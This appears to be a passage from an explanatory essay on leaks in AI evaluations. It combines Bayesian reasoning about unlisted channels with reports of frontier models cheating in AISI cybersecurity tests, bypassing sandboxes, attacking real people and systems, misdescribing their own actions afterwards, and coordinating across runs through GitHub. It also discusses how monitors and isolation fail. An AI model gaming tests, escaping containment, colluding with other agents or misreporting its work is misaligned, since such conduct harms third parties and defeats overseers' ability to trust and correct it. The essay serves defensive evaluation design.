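The evaluator can't show that the list is complete, so they have to allow for an unlisted leak when interpreting the score. Suppose the evaluator has closed every listed channel, and a subject still gets a score far too high for luck. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the test has an unlisted leak big enough to produce that score without any ability. For simplicity, assume that a subject with the ability would certainly score this high.

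As with telepathy, the conclusion depends on how likely the ability seemed beforehand. If it seemed 1% likely, then in 10,000 such tests, 100 subjects would have the ability and get the high score. The other 9,900 would lack it, but a leak would give 2% of them, or 198, the same score. Only 100 of the 298 high scores, about 34%, would come from subjects with the ability.

If the ability seemed 50% likely, 5,000 of the subjects have it, and leaks produce high scores for 100 of the other 5,000. The evaluator can then be about 98% confident in the ability, with the same test and the same doubt about the list. In general, for a prior probability p and a leak probability u, the probability of the ability after a high score is

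p ÷ (p + (1 − p)u).

The table shows the result for other values.

| Chance of an unlisted leak that would produce the score | Ability seemed 1% likely | 10% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 2% | 34% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

With a leak probability of 2%, a score from this test can multiply the odds in favour of the ability by at most 50 (1 divided by 0.02). Adding questions makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't reduce the chance that the whole key leaked. Once luck is an implausible explanation, the evaluator gains more from improving the list than from lengthening the test.

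The evaluator's own feeling of confidence is a poor basis for the 2%. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one. An evaluator who feels 99% sure that a list is complete may be similarly overconfident.

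A better source is the record of similar cases. About one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, according to Slovic and colleagues, and an engineer can use that figure without knowing every way a dam can fail. An evaluator could likewise count how often people later found unlisted leaks in comparable tests that the designers had thought secure. Suppose people found such leaks in ten of 50 tests, and one was large enough to explain a high score. The estimated chance of a leak that large would be 2%, though it should probably be higher because some leaks are never found.

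### Does an open-ended list make a claim untestable?

The same calculation shows when parapsychologists are right to complain that a critic can always think of one more channel.

The ability remains testable even with a 2% allowance for unlisted leaks. A high score raises the probability that the subject has the ability from 1% to 34%. If a subject with the ability would score high nine times out of ten, a low score reduces a starting probability of 50% to about 9%.

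The complaint is justified against a critic who insists that any high score must come from a leak. Such a critic in effect sets the leak probability at 100%, so under the formula the probability that the subject has the ability stays at 1% whatever the score. A critic who raises the leak probability after every good result has the same effect.

Naming another channel shouldn't automatically raise the figure either. The 2% already covers channels nobody had thought of, so if a critic suggests that sound might travel through a ventilation duct, the duct accounts for part of that 2%. The figure should go up only if the suggestion shows that the evaluator was careless or that leaks are more common than the record implied. *Support Theory* gives a reason for caution, since merely describing a leak through the duct makes it seem more likely.

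A specific objection can even help the evaluator. Suppose the duct accounted for a quarter of the 2% leak probability, and a test shows that no sound gets through. The leak probability falls to 1.5%, and the probability that the ability is real, which started at 1%, rises from 34% to 40%.

One experiment may never be enough to establish an extraordinary claim, and more evidence has to come from a test with different weaknesses. If a second evaluator builds a separate test with its own independent 2% chance of a leak, two high scores raise the claim's probability from 1% to about 96%. If the second evaluator reuses the first one's software, a leak in that software would produce both high scores, so the second score would add much less evidence.

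## What changes when the test subject looks for channels itself?

An evaluator can estimate the chance of an unlisted leak from how often people later found leaks in similar tests. That record is a poor guide if the new subject searches for channels and the earlier subjects didn't. Clever Hans strained to see round his blinders, but he couldn't look for the answers elsewhere. An AI agent can open files, write programs and use each error message to plan its next step. A test that was secure with last year's model may therefore leak with a newer one, even if the evaluator has changed nothing.

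### Trying, combining and replacing routes

Suppose an evaluator leaves 20 obscure routes off the channel list because each has only a 1% chance of leading to the answers. An agent that tries all 20 has an 18% chance of finding them (1 − 0.99²⁰) if the routes are independent. Obscurity doesn't protect an answer key from a determined search. Anthropic, which corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores for leaks, found that the model had worked out which benchmark it was taking and reached the answer key.

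An agent can also combine pieces of information that look harmless separately. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An evaluator who listed a username and a file date as separate channels might have marked both as harmless.

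Kemmerer's shared resource matrix can trace information through several steps, but only through the operations listed in its columns. An agent that can write and run code adds operations of its own. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system. An analyst working from the system's design would not have had a column for this program, because the model wrote it during the test.

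An agent can also provoke a leak. In the imaginary coding test, the scorer left compiled tests in a cache where a later agent might come across them. An agent that probes the evaluation software can instead try different inputs until one produces a revealing response.

Closing one channel may only send the agent to another. Poolside's agents went online after the engineers had removed the later project history. The Avalon-M1 team checked 66 sessions in one environment and found that agents had fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of them. This makes it harder to measure a channel's effect by closing it and running the agent again. Suppose an agent gains ten points by copying from the project history, and could gain nine by copying from the web instead. If the evaluator removes only the history, the score falls by one point, and copying seems to have hardly mattered. The evaluator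 would have to close both channels to see the full effect of copying.

### Attempted cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests

AISI's July 2026 analysis of its cybersecurity tests used an AI monitor to read transcripts from five models. The models had to find a flag hidden in a simulated environment and were allowed to hack only within a defined scope. All five tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, including 67 of 475 runs for GPT-5.4.

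| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, a rate of about 13% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. The margins would be wider if the runs included many attempts at the same few tasks.

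AISI tested the monitor on cheating that people had identified, to estimate how much it missed, and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor misses some attempts, but false alarms raise the rates, so they are lower bounds only if missed attempts outnumber false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of GPT-5.4's honest runs, about eight of the 67 cases would be mistakes.

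The monitor may also catch some models more reliably than others. It reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and Opus 4.7 often writes no reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts but only 50% of Opus 4.7's, the true rates would be about 16% and 18%, and the two models' order in the table would reverse.

The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target (including the one the model was running on), and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some runs contained more than one kind of attempt. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models tended to bypass their sandbox restrictions.

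These figures count attempts to cheat, which may have had little effect on the scores. If one in ten of GPT-5.4's 67 attempts had produced the flag, and the model would have solved half of those tasks anyway, cheating would have added three or four successes, or about 0.7 percentage points.

AISI says that it knows of no successful cheating in its published results, where "successful" means not caught. AISI can't know about cheating it didn't catch, so the claim is only as strong as the manual review behind it. AISI warns that its current combination of human reviewers and AI monitors may become less effective as models improve.

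### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

Evaluators can't rely on a model to tell them whether it cheated. When AISI asked models about their cheating attempts, they didn't consistently acknowledge them. The models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and often said the rules had allowed them. AISI suggests that some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding, in which case a sincere answer can still be wrong.

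A model's denial that it tried to cheat is weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 10% of runs, admits to half of those attempts, and never confesses falsely. In 1,000 runs, it would admit to trying in 50 and deny it in the other 950, including 50 in which it did try. A denial would therefore lower the chance that it tried to cheat in a given run only from 10% to about 5%.

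Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, and this chain of thought sometimes shows why they took an action. But Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, according to The Decoder, because the model determines when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

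A model's written reasoning is useful when it mentions cheating. If the model writes that it will look for a published solution, the reviewer knows where to look. Reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is much less informative, and even an explicit concern about the rules doesn't show that the model will follow them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then took a different prohibited action.

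AISI later studied the mismatch between words and actions in Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model that had attacked real people and organisations during one of its tests. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. It agreed that the attack would be harmful, but carried on when allowed to. Rewriting the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks.

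Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never gave a mistaken justification implying that targets were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it continue with its approach. A reviewer who accepted the model's stated reasons would tend to excuse the actions that most needed checking.

This makes the record of an agent's actions more reliable than the agent's own explanation. The harness logs tool calls whether or not the model mentions them, although a reviewer still has to recognise what a call was for. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

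### Communication between runs

Evaluators usually run the same test many times and treat each run as separate evidence. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in separate sandboxes exchanged messages to help each other cheat.

AISI found a smaller case that month, during the test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used this material.

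AISI had put the agents in virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers) to keep them away from its other systems. None of the agents broke out, but they made contact on the public internet, which AISI had let them use to download tools. An evaluator who listed only the resources the virtual machines shared would have found nothing wrong.

Communication between agents can turn a rare leak into a common one. Suppose an evaluator does 100 runs one after another, and each agent has a 1% chance of finding the answers by itself. If the runs are separate, an average of one will contain a leak. If the first agent to succeed leaves the answers where all later agents can read them, the average rises to about 37.

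When the test subject looks for channels itself, a large number of runs is much weaker evidence that the result is reliable, because the successes after the first leak may all depend on one discovery.

### Denying access by default

An evaluator who tries to list and close every route is at a disadvantage against an agent that needs to find only one the evaluator missed. The evaluator can instead deny all access by default and allow only what the task needs. This still requires a list, but only of permitted routes, so it is usually much shorter.

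Mistakes are also easier to notice this way, because if the evaluator forgets to allow a software package, the installation fails and an error appears in the transcript. When the evaluator lists what to block instead, an agent may copy answers from a forgotten website without anyone finding out. A permitted route can still carry answers, like the package server that supplied later versions of the project, so the evaluator has to examine everything on the shorter list.

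The denial also has to be enforceable. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scheme from March 2026 that scores each layer of a sandbox's defences from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing enforces the limit, and 1 means a program can ignore or bypass it. At 2, software enforces the limit against the program, but a human operator could change it. At 3, the core of the operating system enforces the limit, and nobody can reverse it once it is in place. A score of 4 means the limit is structural.

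By this standard, an instruction in the prompt not to look up the answer would score 1 at best. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents in its July incident to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not clearly been necessary before. *Securing AI testing environments*, November 2026 guidance from the Australian government, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions and short-lived passwords or keys that operators can quickly revoke. It also tells testers to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, which amounts to listing channels.

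AISI now requires a positive reason for giving agents internet access, which its cybersecurity tests used to allow by default. OpenAI goes further for training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it trains its most advanced models without live internet access, in sandboxes and virtual machines on a cluster cut off from the internet. To check the separation, it has teams of its strongest models try to get online, escape, or communicate with agents they aren't supposed to reach. An evaluator can use the results to add routes that people missed to the list of channels. AISI has likewise used advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform.

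Keeping the answers off the test system until grading, as the Avalon-M1 team now generally does, reduces the damage if the other precautions fail, because an agent that takes over the whole machine before grading still won't find the answers there. This doesn't help if the answers are also public or the model already remembers them.

Live monitoring can stop a run before an agent uses a leak or passes it on. In AISI's incident, the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not detect it until 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. A monitor built to watch the test itself could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

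AISI now also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. Such mistakes probably encourage agents to search for other routes, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and promised to tighten internet access, monitor tests as they run, and reconsider how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. It described the work as a first phase.

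### Isolation or training

Coder's chief executive thinks the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face would have gone very differently if OpenAI had configured its sandbox properly. On this view, a few strong barriers leave few enough possible routes for people to check, so an evaluator doesn't have to anticipate everything a clever agent might do.

Several incidents support him. The AISI agents used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems through test environments supplied by other companies. In a separate OpenAI test, the model had internet access even though it had been told it didn't. Stronger enforcement and a check of the actual connection could have prevented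 that.

But the same article says that OpenAI's agents escaped before the Hugging Face attack by using a previously unknown weakness in software that handled package downloads. A review of the settings wouldn't have revealed it, just as a complete matrix wouldn't have revealed Spectre. A subject that looks for such faults is more likely to find them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

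The other approach is to remove the motive to search by training models not to cheat, which AISI calls "a more fundamental fix". More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often in its tests, so AISI concludes that the details of training have a substantial influence on how often models cheat. But it also points out that developers have known about such behaviour for more than a year without eliminating it. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so newer models aren't reliably better behaved.

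Evaluators would still need a channel list even if the training succeeded. An honest model may remember an answer from its training data, or find one in a file it has good reason to open. The evaluator would also need evidence that the training had worked, and a model's assurances and written reasoning are poor evidence. Some evaluators also want to know what a model could do if it tried to break the rules, which is why AISI switches off some safeguards when it tests for dangerous abilities.

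Isolation currently gives the evaluator better reason to trust a score than training the model not to cheat, because people can test a barrier without relying on what the subject says. Training still helps because any barrier can fail, and fewer attempts give it fewer chances to fail. OpenAI uses both and says it can't yet depend fully on either. If a model tries to cheat in 10% of runs and one attempt in 100 succeeds, one run in 1,000 contains a successful attempt. If a more capable model succeeded in one attempt in ten, training would have to cut attempts to 1% of runs to keep that rate the same.
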